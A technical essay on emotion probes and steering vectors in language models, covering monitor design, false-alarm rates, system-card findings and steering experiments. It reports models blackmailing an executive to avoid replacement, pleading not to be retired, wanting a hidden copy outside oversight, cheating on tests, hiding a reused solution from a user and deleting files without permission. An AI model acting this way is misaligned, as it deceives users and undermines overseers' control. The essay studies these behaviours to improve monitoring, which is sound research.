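The cost of a two-axis monitor is easiest to see with fear and anger. Suppose a model represents emotions along three perpendicular axes: valence, arousal and control, the dimension that seems to separate anger from fear in human ratings. Let the two emotion vectors be

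fear = (−0.60, 0.48, −0.64)

anger = (−0.60, 0.48, 0.64)

Both have length 1. Their cosine is 0.18, so they point in quite different directions, but their first two coordinates are the same. The table shows the readings for three activations.

| What is active | Activation | Valence | Arousal | Fear probe | Anger probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear at strength 5 | (−3, 2.4, −3.2) | −3 | 2.4 | 5.0 | 0.9 |
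| Anger at strength 5 | (−3, 2.4, 3.2) | −3 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 5.0 |
| Both at strength 2.5 | (−3, 2.4, 0) | −3 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The two-axis readout is identical in all three rows, and better calibration can't separate them because the projection discards the third coordinate. In Claude, the two vectors also differ in the words they make more likely, "panic" and "terror" for *afraid* and "rage" and "fury" for *angry*.

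A valence score near zero is also ambiguous. If a passage activates a pleasant and an unpleasant state equally, the two cancel, and the passage scores about the same as neutral text such as assembly instructions. Two axes built from ordinary emotion vectors also wouldn't reliably show whose emotion it is, since Claude has nearly orthogonal vectors for the present speaker's emotions and the other speaker's.

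Real emotion vectors are less tidy than the example. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, *outraged* and *nervous* fall in the same quadrant of Gemma 2 27B's main plane but at different points, so a two-axis monitor would still show some of the difference between them.

When vectors are projected onto a plane, the share of the average squared distance between pairs that remains equals the share of variance the plane captures. In Gemma 2 27B, the first two components keep 40 percent. Pairs that differ mainly in valence, such as *cheerful* and *terrified*, keep more than that, and pairs such as fear and anger probably keep less. Hollowell suggests testing whether the third component matches dominance, which might separate fear from anger. Adding that component would raise the overall share to 52 percent.

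### The false alarms from 171 probes

Keeping every probe produces more false alarms, because each added probe can be set off by accident, even if ordinary text exceeds its threshold only 1 percent of the time. Each probe also needs its own threshold, because the vectors differ in length. In Gemma, pleasant emotions tend to have longer vectors (length and valence correlate at 0.41), so a common threshold on raw scores would tend to produce more alarms for them.

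If the errors are independent, the chance that none of n probes fires is 0.99 multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

171 probes: 1 − 0.99¹⁷¹ = 1 − 0.179 ≈ 82%

8 probes: 1 − 0.99⁸ = 1 − 0.923 ≈ 7.7%

2 probes: 1 − 0.99² ≈ 2.0%

With 171 probes, then, a single alarm would be almost no evidence of a real problem. The average number of false alarms is 1.71 per reading whether or not the errors are independent. Dependence only changes how the false alarms cluster. At the extreme, 171 identical probes would all fire on the same 1 percent of readings and stay silent on the rest.

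Raising the thresholds reduces false alarms but makes the probes miss more. Hollowell measured how far each vector's score on its own stories lies above its average score on ordinary text, in standard deviations of the ordinary scores. The median distance was 2.08 and the smallest was 1.01. If scores on both kinds of text follow bell curves with the same spread, we can work out how often a matching story would trigger the probe.

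| Vector | Distance in standard deviations | Detected, with 1% false alarms per probe | Detected, with 1% false alarms across all 171 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Playful*, the most distinct | 3.86 | 94% | 50% |
| Median vector | 2.08 | 40% | 4% |
| Least distinct vector | 1.01 | 9% | 0.2% |

Averaging over a passage would probably improve all these figures, because it smooths out fluctuations between tokens. Unfortunately for anyone monitoring for distress, the least distinct vectors in the table are those for general distress words such as *troubled*, *upset*, *unhappy* and *hurt*, probably because ordinary text contains so much mild distress.

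The figure of eight probes comes from the participation ratio of Gemma 2 27B's emotion vectors, which is about 8.4. This ratio is only a rough guide to how many independent tests the 171 overlapping probes provide.

The participation ratio is computed from the angles between the vectors, which may not match how their scores behave on the monitored text. It also gives more weight to directions with more variance, but in an alarm system where each probe has its own 1 percent threshold, every probe fires equally often, however little its vector contributes to the total variance.

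Even with scores instead of angles, the ratio reflects how probes vary together over all readings, whereas alarms happen only at the extremes. Take two probes whose scores follow bell curves and correlate at 0.8. The participation ratio of their correlations is

PR = 2² / (2 + 2 × 0.8²) = 4/3.28 ≈ 1.2

Yet both scores pass their 1 percent thresholds together on only about 0.38 percent of readings. At least one passes on 1 + 1 − 0.38 = 1.62 percent, which is the rate for about 1.6 independent probes. For scores like these, using the participation ratio as the number of tests underestimates the false alarms. But real scores may not follow bell curves, and extreme scores from related probes can coincide much more often.

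### Sixteen fear vectors, 72 peaks

Hollowell found such agreement among Gemma's emotion vectors. He ran 47,274 documents of ordinary text through the model and kept the 20 short windows of text that scored highest on each vector. The 16 vectors for fear-related words yielded 320 windows, but these contained only 72 distinct peaks. Identical vectors would have produced 20 peaks, and unrelated vectors close to 320. At their highest scores, the 16 vectors covered about as much text as three or four unrelated ones would.

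*Frightened* and *scared* shared 19 of their 20 windows, as did *on edge* and *unnerved*. Hollowell describes the whole family as acting like "a single racing-heart detector". The joy vectors overlapped even more at the top, where eight of the ten scored highest on the same token in the same document.

That token was a digit. For 36 of the 171 vectors, the highest-scoring token was a numeral, usually from a label such as NAME_1, which one of the text collections uses in place of people's names. Altogether, 90 vectors (52.6 percent) peaked on a numeral, a punctuation mark or other symbol, a function word such as "the", or blank space. Most of the highest-scoring passages for *desperate* and *surprised* had no relevant emotional content. Their peaks fell on words like "don't" and on citations, and a patent for a combustion engine ranked highly for both.

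Random directions peaked on the same kinds of token even more often, 66 percent of the time, so extreme scores seem to fall on these tokens in general, and some of this pattern has little to do with emotion. The emotion vectors still located the emotion within a passage poorly. Of the 3,420 top-scoring documents, 148 contained the emotion word itself, and the highest score fell on that word in only nine of those 148.

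Scores over a whole passage are more trustworthy than scores at single tokens, since Hollowell judged the top passages to be generally emotionally apt even where the peak token was not. This is a reason to average a monitor's scores over passages. There is also reason to merge near-synonyms before counting alerts, because sixteen fear alerts about one racing heart amount to little more than one piece of evidence.

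### Emotion probes in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic publishes a system card, a report of safety tests, with each major model. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, describes two uses of emotion probes.

One is to find training transcripts that people should read. During most of the training that followed pretraining, Anthropic ran probes on every transcript, covering emotions as well as dishonesty, cheating on tasks and awareness of being tested. A pipeline built on Claude grouped and filtered the highest-scoring transcripts, and people reviewed the most concerning ones. Sorting by score in this way lets a developer match the number of alerts to the reviewers' time, which avoids some of the trouble with fixed thresholds. The card describes three cases that emotion probes picked out:

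- "Feeling bored": a coding agent found the finished solution in the project's history, used it, and didn't mention this in its report to the user.
- "Feeling anxious": a writer sent furious, profane messages about drafting errors, while the model's visible reasoning calmly accepted the criticism as legitimate.
- "Feeling resigned": the model wound down a very long optimisation session without ever mentioning tiredness.

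All three emotions are unpleasant, and boredom and resignation are both low in arousal, so a two-axis monitor might have given the first and third cases similar scores. The individual probes did not explain the cases either. Nobody would infer cheating from boredom, and Anthropic calls the match between the two unexpected.

The investigators interpreted the transcripts with a natural language autoencoder, which translates an activation into a short description. For the angry writer, it described the user as "manipulative/abusive", although no such word appears in the conversation. Because these descriptions aren't limited to a fixed list of emotions, they can capture what a set of probes leaves out. They can also be wrong, and Anthropic doesn't treat them as reliable accounts of what the model is thinking.

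Anthropic also uses probes to assess model welfare. It reports some individually and averages others into six clusters: sadness, fear, anger, urgency, joy and tranquility. It subtracts each probe's average on neutral factual questions from its reading, which is often taken at the token that opens the assistant's turn. Six clusters are few enough to plot but still distinguish fear from anger.

On 41 questions about the model's own circumstances, probes for sadness, fear, anger and urgency scored lower than on messages from distressed users, while those for joy and tranquility scored higher. This is a weak comparison, since most everyday questions would presumably show the same pattern. The scores became more positive when the question began with a greeting from Anthropic's model welfare team. That could reflect how the model represents its situation or just the friendly wording, and Anthropic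 cautions that the probes respond to surface features of the text.

Anthropic also compared the probes with the model's self-ratings. In automated interviews, Mythos 5 rated its sentiment about aspects of its situation at 4.51 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 is neutral. Among 57 individual emotion probes, the strongest correlations with these ratings included 0.40 for *refreshed* and −0.37 for *exasperated*. The signs make sense, but a correlation of 0.40 accounts for only 16 percent of the variation in the ratings. It is unclear whether the weak correlations are mainly due to the probes or to the ratings, since such self-ratings can be unreliable. Anthropic looked at the transcripts where probes and ratings diverged most and found no clear case of the model's text hiding an internal state.

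Comparisons with expressed emotion give similar figures. *Section 5*, an outside summary of the welfare findings for Claude Mythos Preview (an earlier model from April 2026), lists correlations of 0.18 to 0.46 between probe readings and another model's judgments of the emotion expressed. It also lists a word-by-word chart of valence, so Anthropic has reduced emotion readings to a single axis for at least some purposes. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by thezvi, reports that Claude Opus 4.7's self-reports and internal emotion representations were both positive.

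The June card also has a case where two axes missed a difference between models. Anthropic scored the text of training transcripts for valence and arousal on scales from 1 to 9, without using probes. Every model averaged between 5 and 6 for valence and between 6 and 6.5 for arousal. Mythos 5 averaged 5.50 for valence, compared with 5.59 for Mythos Preview. Its average for arousal was 6.44, compared with 6.33 for Opus 4.8.

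Separate ratings of particular behaviours distinguished the models. In Opus 4.8, frustration was mostly long, anxious uncertainty in which the model couldn't settle on an answer. In Mythos 5, it came more in sudden outbursts, often with swearing. Averaging hides some of this difference because such episodes made up a small part of the transcripts. But even a valence-arousal plot of the episodes alone might not have separated the two kinds of frustration, because anxiety and angry frustration are both unpleasant and activated, like the fear and anger in the example above.

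Narrower probes can help when developers know what to look for. Early versions of one safeguard, which altered the model's capabilities while it ran, caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress. Anthropic then tracked distress with internal probes and outward signs, and reports that the version it launched did not increase distress.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 again uses a natural language autoencoder to look for internal states that the model doesn't put into words. The model's average self-rated sentiment was 4.41, close to that of Mythos 5. Training text that expressed distress was slightly less common than in other recent models, and only about 1 percent of that distress came from broken or impossible tasks.

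*Opus 4.7 Part 3 Model Welfare* warns that relying on self-reports and emotion representations risks optimising those measures instead of welfare itself. Anthropic states in the June card that it never used probe scores directly as a training signal, but it did sometimes fix training problems that the probes had revealed, which could still favour models that score well. The risk is probably greater with fewer axes. On a valence chart, a change in training has to shift only one number to look like an improvement. With six clusters, the same change might lower sadness but visibly raise urgency.

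### One axis for persona drift

A single axis can work well for tracking one quantity, such as how far a model has moved from its usual assistant role. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three open models play 275 characters and compared each character's average activations. The largest component of the differences ran from roles close to the ordinary assistant to more fantastical ones, such as ghosts. The same axis appeared in models that had only been pretrained, where its assistant end corresponded to helpful human roles such as consultants and coaches.

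Researchers can track a model's activations along this axis during a conversation. Movement away from the assistant end predicted persona drift, in which a model slips into harmful or bizarre behaviour that is out of character. Drift was especially common when users were emotionally vulnerable or asked the model to reflect on its own workings. Emotional conversations can move a model along the axis even though it does not measure an emotion, so it could be useful to monitor alongside a set of emotion probes.

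Like a valence score, a position on this axis shows how far the model has moved but not what it has moved towards. Anthropic's June card gives three examples of drift in Mythos 5, all from simulated therapy sessions. Anthropic measured the drift there with a model that read the transcripts, not with a probe. In one example, Mythos 5 complained that Anthropic was ungrateful and asked to be thanked. In another, it wrote that it wanted a hidden copy of itself to run without Anthropic's oversight, and in the third, it pleaded not to be retired. When Anthropic added its interview questions to the end of these transcripts, Mythos 5 rated its situation lower than in the ordinary interviews. A drift score could flag all three conversations, but a reviewer would have to read them to find the one about escaping oversight.

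## Steering: does moving one state move the others?

Steering a model towards calm to stop it cheating on hard tasks might also make it less desperate, which would be welcome, or more willing to agree with anything the user says. These side effects depend partly on the angles between the directions that represent each state and partly on how later layers process the change.

### What the angle predicts

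Let a and b be directions of length 1 for two states. Steering adds α times a to the activation h, so the score on b becomes

(h + αa) · b = h · b + α cos(a, b)

At the layer where the push is applied, each unit of push along a adds exactly cos(a, b) to the score on b, whatever the text. With a cosine of 0.26, the score on b rises by about a quarter of the push.

A change in b that is a quarter the size of the change in a can still be large relative to b's usual variation. Suppose scores on ordinary text have a standard deviation of 2 along a but only 0.5 along b. A push of 2 units along a is then one standard deviation for a, but it also adds 0.52 to the score on b, which is slightly more than one standard deviation for b.

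The experimenter can cancel the side effect by pushing along a − 0.26b instead. The score on b then stays the same, and the score on a rises by 1 − 0.26² = 0.93 per unit, only 7 percent less than without the correction. This doesn't work for near-synonyms such as *afraid* and *scared*, which are so nearly parallel in Gemma 2 27B that cancelling the change in one would leave less than 3 percent of the push on the other.

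### What the later layers change

The model's output depends on more than these scores. A small push along a changes any measure of the output by roughly α(g · a), where g is the gradient of that measure and points in the direction that increases it fastest. The cosine between a and b predicts the side effect on b's expression only if the gradient of that expression points along b, which it often doesn't.

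Steering along one direction can affect another less or more than the angle between them suggests. *PERSONA* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.60 between its vectors for nervousness and carelessness, but steering with the nervousness vector made the text more careless by only 18 percent as much as it made it more nervous. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, raised arousal by steering along a valence axis perpendicular to it. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that steering along one direction, or removing it, can change how strongly later layers represent another direction at right angles to it.

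Sometimes the effect is different in kind. When Sofroniew and colleagues added Claude's vector for the other speaker's anger, Claude apologised.

Steering with the same vector can also have different side effects in different contexts. Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with twelve emotion vectors and measured the probability of each vector's emotion word. After "He feels", each vector made its own word more likely and the other words less likely. After "I feel", some related words also became more likely. The *desperate* vector raised the probabilities of *angry*, *guilty*, *afraid* and *nervous*, and the *sad* vector raised that of *loving*, although the cosines between the vectors were the same in both contexts.

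Some of the drop after "He feels" is automatic, because the probabilities of all possible next words add up to 100 percent. If steering raises one word from 10 to 55 percent, the others must fall from 90 to 45 percent in total, so a word that steering doesn't otherwise affect loses half its probability. Comparing the other words with one another would avoid this problem.

*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that directions for the Big Five personality traits worked well as probes, but explicit personality cues in the prompt easily overrode their steering effects.

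### Preferences follow valence fairly closely

Probe scores for *blissful* and *hostile* predict which of 64 activities Claude prefers, as the section on monitoring described. To test whether the vectors also change preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues steered on the words describing half of the activities and left the other half unsteered. They did this with 35 emotion vectors, each at a strength of 0.5, meaning the added vector was half as long as a typical activation.

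They measured preferences with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Steering with *blissful* raised the steered activities' ratings by 212 points on average, and steering with *hostile* lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if Claude chose an activity over an alternative half the time without steering, it would choose that activity 77 percent of the time with *blissful* and 15 percent of the time with *hostile*.

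Across the 35 emotions, the steering effect correlated at 0.85 with how well the emotion's probe predicted preferences. The correlation was 0.87 in the base model, so the link probably forms in pretraining. For *blissful* and *hostile*, the probes predicted preferences about equally well at all tested layers, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers. A probe can evidently detect a signal at layers where changing it doesn't strongly affect the choice.

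Probes tended to track preferences better for emotions that Claude rated as more pleasant. The correlation was 0.76, so valence accounts for 58 percent of the variation. Low-arousal emotions also tended to go with preferred activities. Valence and arousal were uncorrelated across the words, so arousal seems to contribute independently.

Steering may also have changed how Claude understood the activities. At a strength of 0.3, steering toward *blissful* made it describe defrauding elderly people as "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, the strength used in the preference test, its description was about spreading happiness and no longer mentioned fraud. Some of the 212 points may therefore come from Claude losing track of what the activity was.

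Preferences alone aren't enough to determine how many causal dimensions there are, because the experiment measures a single outcome. However different the 35 vectors are, each can only raise or lower that outcome, so finding a second causal dimension would require measuring at least one more.

### Blackmail does not

Sofroniew and colleagues also steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a test of blackmail, using an early version because the final one recognised the test too often to be useful. The model played an email assistant called Alex, which learned that a new system would replace it within minutes and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed the executive in 22 percent of runs.

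If unpleasant states made blackmail more likely and pleasant ones made it less likely, valence would be enough to predict the results:

| Push | Change in valence | Blackmail | Does valence predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards *desperate* | more unpleasant | rises to 72% | yes |
| Away from *calm* | more unpleasant | rises to 66% | yes |
| Towards *calm* | more pleasant | falls to 0% | yes |
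| Away from *desperate* | more pleasant | falls to 0% | yes |
| Towards *happy* | more pleasant | falls | yes |
| Towards *sad* | more unpleasant | falls | no |
| Towards *angry* | more unpleasant | peaks at a low strength, then falls | partly |
| Away from *nervous* | more pleasant | rises |  no |

The first four rows, at a strength of 0.05, all fit the hypothesis, so a study limited to *desperate* and *calm* would have found nothing beyond valence.

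*Sad* and *desperate* are both unpleasant and belong to the same cluster of Claude's emotion vectors, but steering towards them has opposite effects on the blackmail rate. Arousal could explain this difference, since desperation is more activated than sadness, but it can't easily explain the results for *nervous*. Steering away from *nervous* and steering towards *calm* should both make the state more pleasant and less activated, yet the first raises the blackmail rate and the second eliminates blackmail. In the transcripts, the less nervous model is confident and has few moral reservations, so the *nervous* vector may represent some hesitation about doing wrong as well as discomfort.

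The decreases in blackmail are weaker evidence than the increases, because blackmail takes several steps of planning and almost any disturbance could interrupt it. But even if *sad* only disrupts the plan, *sad* still lacks whatever makes *desperate* increase blackmail.

At a strength of 0.1, the angry model told the whole company about the affair, so it had nothing left to threaten to reveal. Steering strongly away from *calm* often had the same result. Neither case is scored as blackmail, so the fall in blackmail at high levels of anger also isn't a return to good behaviour.

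### Cheating, flattery and deleted files

Sofroniew and colleagues report how steering affects cheating on code only for *desperate* and *calm*. They used seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution can pass. As the steering strength for *desperate* increased from −0.1 to +0.1, cheating rose from about 5 percent to about 70 percent. Over the same range for *calm*, it fell from about 65 percent to 10 percent. Valence would predict both results, so we can't tell whether anything else matters without results for a second unpleasant emotion, such as *sad*.

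The transcripts suggest that the *desperate* and *calm* vectors may have different effects. On one task, steering towards *desperate* at a strength of 0.05 and steering away from *calm* at the same strength each raised the cheating rate from 30 to 100 percent. The text showed no clear sign of emotion with *desperate* steering, but steering away from *calm* produced text in capitals, including a question about whether the model was supposed to "CHEAT". If this pattern holds over many transcripts, the two vectors affect cheating and visible agitation in different proportions, which a single axis could not produce.

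The results for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users inappropriately, fit valence better. Steering toward *happy*, *loving* or *calm* made Claude more sycophantic, and steering away from them made it less sycophantic but harsher. Steering toward *desperate*, *angry* or *afraid* also made it harsher, though the effect on sycophancy varied with steering strength. An axis from harsh to sycophantic accounts for most of these results.

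For example, a user claimed their paintings predicted disasters. Without steering, Claude politely suggested coincidence. Steered towards *loving*, it told the user to paint "sunrise after storms". Steered away from *calm*, it swore and demanded they see a psychiatrist.

Anthropic tested steering in a later model, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, by rerunning real coding sessions from just before the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files. Steering with *peaceful* and *relaxed* vectors made destructive actions more common, while vectors for frustration and paranoia made them rarer. The unpleasant states seemed to make the model stop and think, which Anthropic compares to rumination in people. Vectors for being cautious or perfectionist had the same effect as those for the unpleasant emotions.

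Valence predicts these results, but with the opposite sign from most of the blackmail results. That alone doesn't require a second dimension, since one axis can promote one behaviour and suppress another. It is still a practical problem, because a developer who made a model calmer to prevent blackmail might get more deleted files. (The two experiments used different models, so nobody has shown this trade-off in a single one.)

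### One direction with four effects

Everything so far assumes that a direction has one characteristic effect, which grows with the strength of the push. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, reports two experiments in which this assumption fails. The linear representation hypothesis is that directions in activation space correspond to the concepts a network uses. Two further ideas often go with it: a stronger push produces more of the concept, and adding two directions combines their concepts.

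In the first experiment, Hewitt trained a single vector that, at four different strengths, steers a model towards four different tasks, including writing with negative sentiment. In the second, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steer well towards their own task but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task.

A small imaginary network shows how the second result is possible. Its activation has two entries, x and y, and its text has three qualities:

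happy = max(0, x − y)

focused = max(0, y − x)

angry = max(0, x + y − 1)

Adding (1, 0) to an activation of zero produces only happy text, and adding (0, 1) produces only focused text. Adding both gives x = y = 1, so happiness and focus are both zero and the text is only angry. Effects like this are not very surprising, because transformers contain many units that stay near zero until their input passes some threshold.

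This makes counting directions an unreliable way to count causal dimensions. Hewitt's first vector is one direction but has four effects. The count can also be too high, because very different vectors can have the same effect, and ten vectors that produce one state could be mistaken for ten separate causes. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that large families of vectors produce indistinguishable behaviour. On the forum LessWrong, jacob g w also describes finding several steering vectors that trigger very similar behaviour.

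A vector that steers well may not match anything the model uses. *Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla) tested four ways of making steering vectors for 950 concepts in the assistant version of Gemma 2 2B. If the vectors captured the model's own concepts, a sparse autoencoder should have broken them down into the matching features, but at most 0.4 percent of the matching features appeared among the top 20. This may be partly due to how the autoencoder divides activations into features.

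### What defenders of linear directions can answer

One could object that Hewitt's vectors are unnatural, because Hewitt used an optimiser to search for vectors with these effects, whereas an emotion vector is an average over text that shows the emotion. An optimiser can search thousands of dimensions and find regions that the model's activations may never reach in ordinary use.

Hewitt anticipates this and disagrees, arguing that averages in such a space are odd too, and that trained vectors steer better while damaging the text less. Hewitt asks anyone who relies on the distinction to define "natural" precisely and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples.

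The evidence from Claude gives each side some support. *Desperate* and *calm* are averages, and cheating changed steadily in the expected direction as their strength increased. But *angry* is also an average, and its effect on blackmail reversed. Anthropic saw something similar with a feature for unsafe code in Mythos Preview. Steering strongly towards the feature made the model refuse to search for passwords and other credentials, while steering away from it made the model not consider searching. So the effect of a natural vector can also change with strength, though none of these changes is as extreme as four unrelated tasks.

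A better reply is to claim linearity only for particular directions. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear and objects only to relying on linearity in general. Researchers can check whether a particular direction is linear. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that steering works better when the activations for and against a behaviour are well separated, and is unreliable when no coherent direction represents the behaviour.

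Small pushes are also more reliable than large ones for counting dimensions, because almost any network responds nearly linearly to a small enough push. Within that range, doubling a push roughly doubles its effect, and the effects of two pushes add up. Hewitt's examples must use pushes outside that range, since within it a single direction could not switch between four tasks. Researchers can therefore still count causal dimensions, but only around a particular set of texts and for pushes of limited size.

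### A matrix of effects

A direct test would steer each state in turn and measure all the others. The results form a matrix M, with a row for each state steered and a column for each outcome measured. For small pushes, each entry is

Mᵢⱼ = vᵢ · gⱼ

where vᵢ is the steering direction for state i and gⱼ is the gradient of outcome j. The rank of M, the number of rows that are not combinations of other rows, is the number of causal dimensions that these directions and outcomes can reveal.

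For two of the imaginary models from the first section, the matrix shows how much a unit push changes the happy and interested tones:

| Push | Geometric only: happy, interested | Causal only: happy, interested |
|---|---|---|
| Along wellbeing | 1, 1 | 0.8, 0 |
| Along interest | 1, 1 | 0, 0.8 |
| Rank | 1 | 2 |

The Claude results suggest a rank of at least 2. Steering toward *happy* or *sad* lowers blackmail. If *happy* also raises preferences and *sad* lowers them, as their valence suggests, the two rows cannot be multiples of each other, whatever the effect sizes. This assumes that the drops in blackmail are specific to the emotions and not just disruption from steering.

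In practice every measured matrix has full rank, because noise makes each row slightly different. A better summary uses the singular values s₁, s₂ and so on, which give the size of the matrix's effect along each of its main directions:

effective rank = (Σ sₖ)² / Σ sₖ²

This has the same form as the participation ratio, and the two counts are directly comparable. If each outcome followed only its own state's direction, M would be the table of cosines. For four states with a cosine of 0.26 between every pair, the effective rank would be 16/(4 + 12 × 0.26²) = 3.3. A value well below 3.3 would mean the later layers merge the states, and a value near 4 would mean the later layers separate them.

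Parts of such a matrix exist. Sofroniew and colleagues' twelve vectors and twelve emotion words form a matrix for each of the two prompts, but the outcomes are single words. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer because people rated several emotions in text steered towards each target. With the other factors set aside, the target emotion explained 62 percent of the variance in ratings of joy, 54 percent for fear and only 40 percent for sadness. Steering strength also explained 49 percent of the variance in how comprehensible the text was, so damaged text could easily be mistaken for an emotional side effect.

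A full version would need the following steps:

1. Choose outcomes that describe what the model writes and does. Include blackmail, cheating and destructive actions as well as emotional tone, since tone alone could miss differences such as the one between *sad* and *desperate*.
2. Steer each state in both directions at several small strengths, over many prompts, and keep only the range in which the effects grow in proportion to the push.
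3. Steer with random directions of the same length, and track general damage. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* recommends short versions of standard benchmarks and a check on how well the steered model still predicts good text.
4. Divide each outcome by its normal variation without steering. The units matter: in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), similar steering strengths changed internal emotion scores by as little as 16 in one model and as much as 7,591 in another. Rescaling a column doesn't change the exact rank, but it does change the effective rank.
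5. Compute the matrix separately from two halves of the runs, and count only the dimensions that appear in both.
6. Push along pairs of states at once and compare the result with the sum of the separate effects.

The last step checks for Hewitt's second result, which a matrix built by pushing one state at a time could not detect. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) does a related check for personality. It extracts a direction for each combination of traits and measures how much of it the single-trait directions explain. For emotions, one could build a vector from stories about people who are both sad and calm, then test whether it lowers blackmail by as much as the *sad* and *calm* vectors do together.
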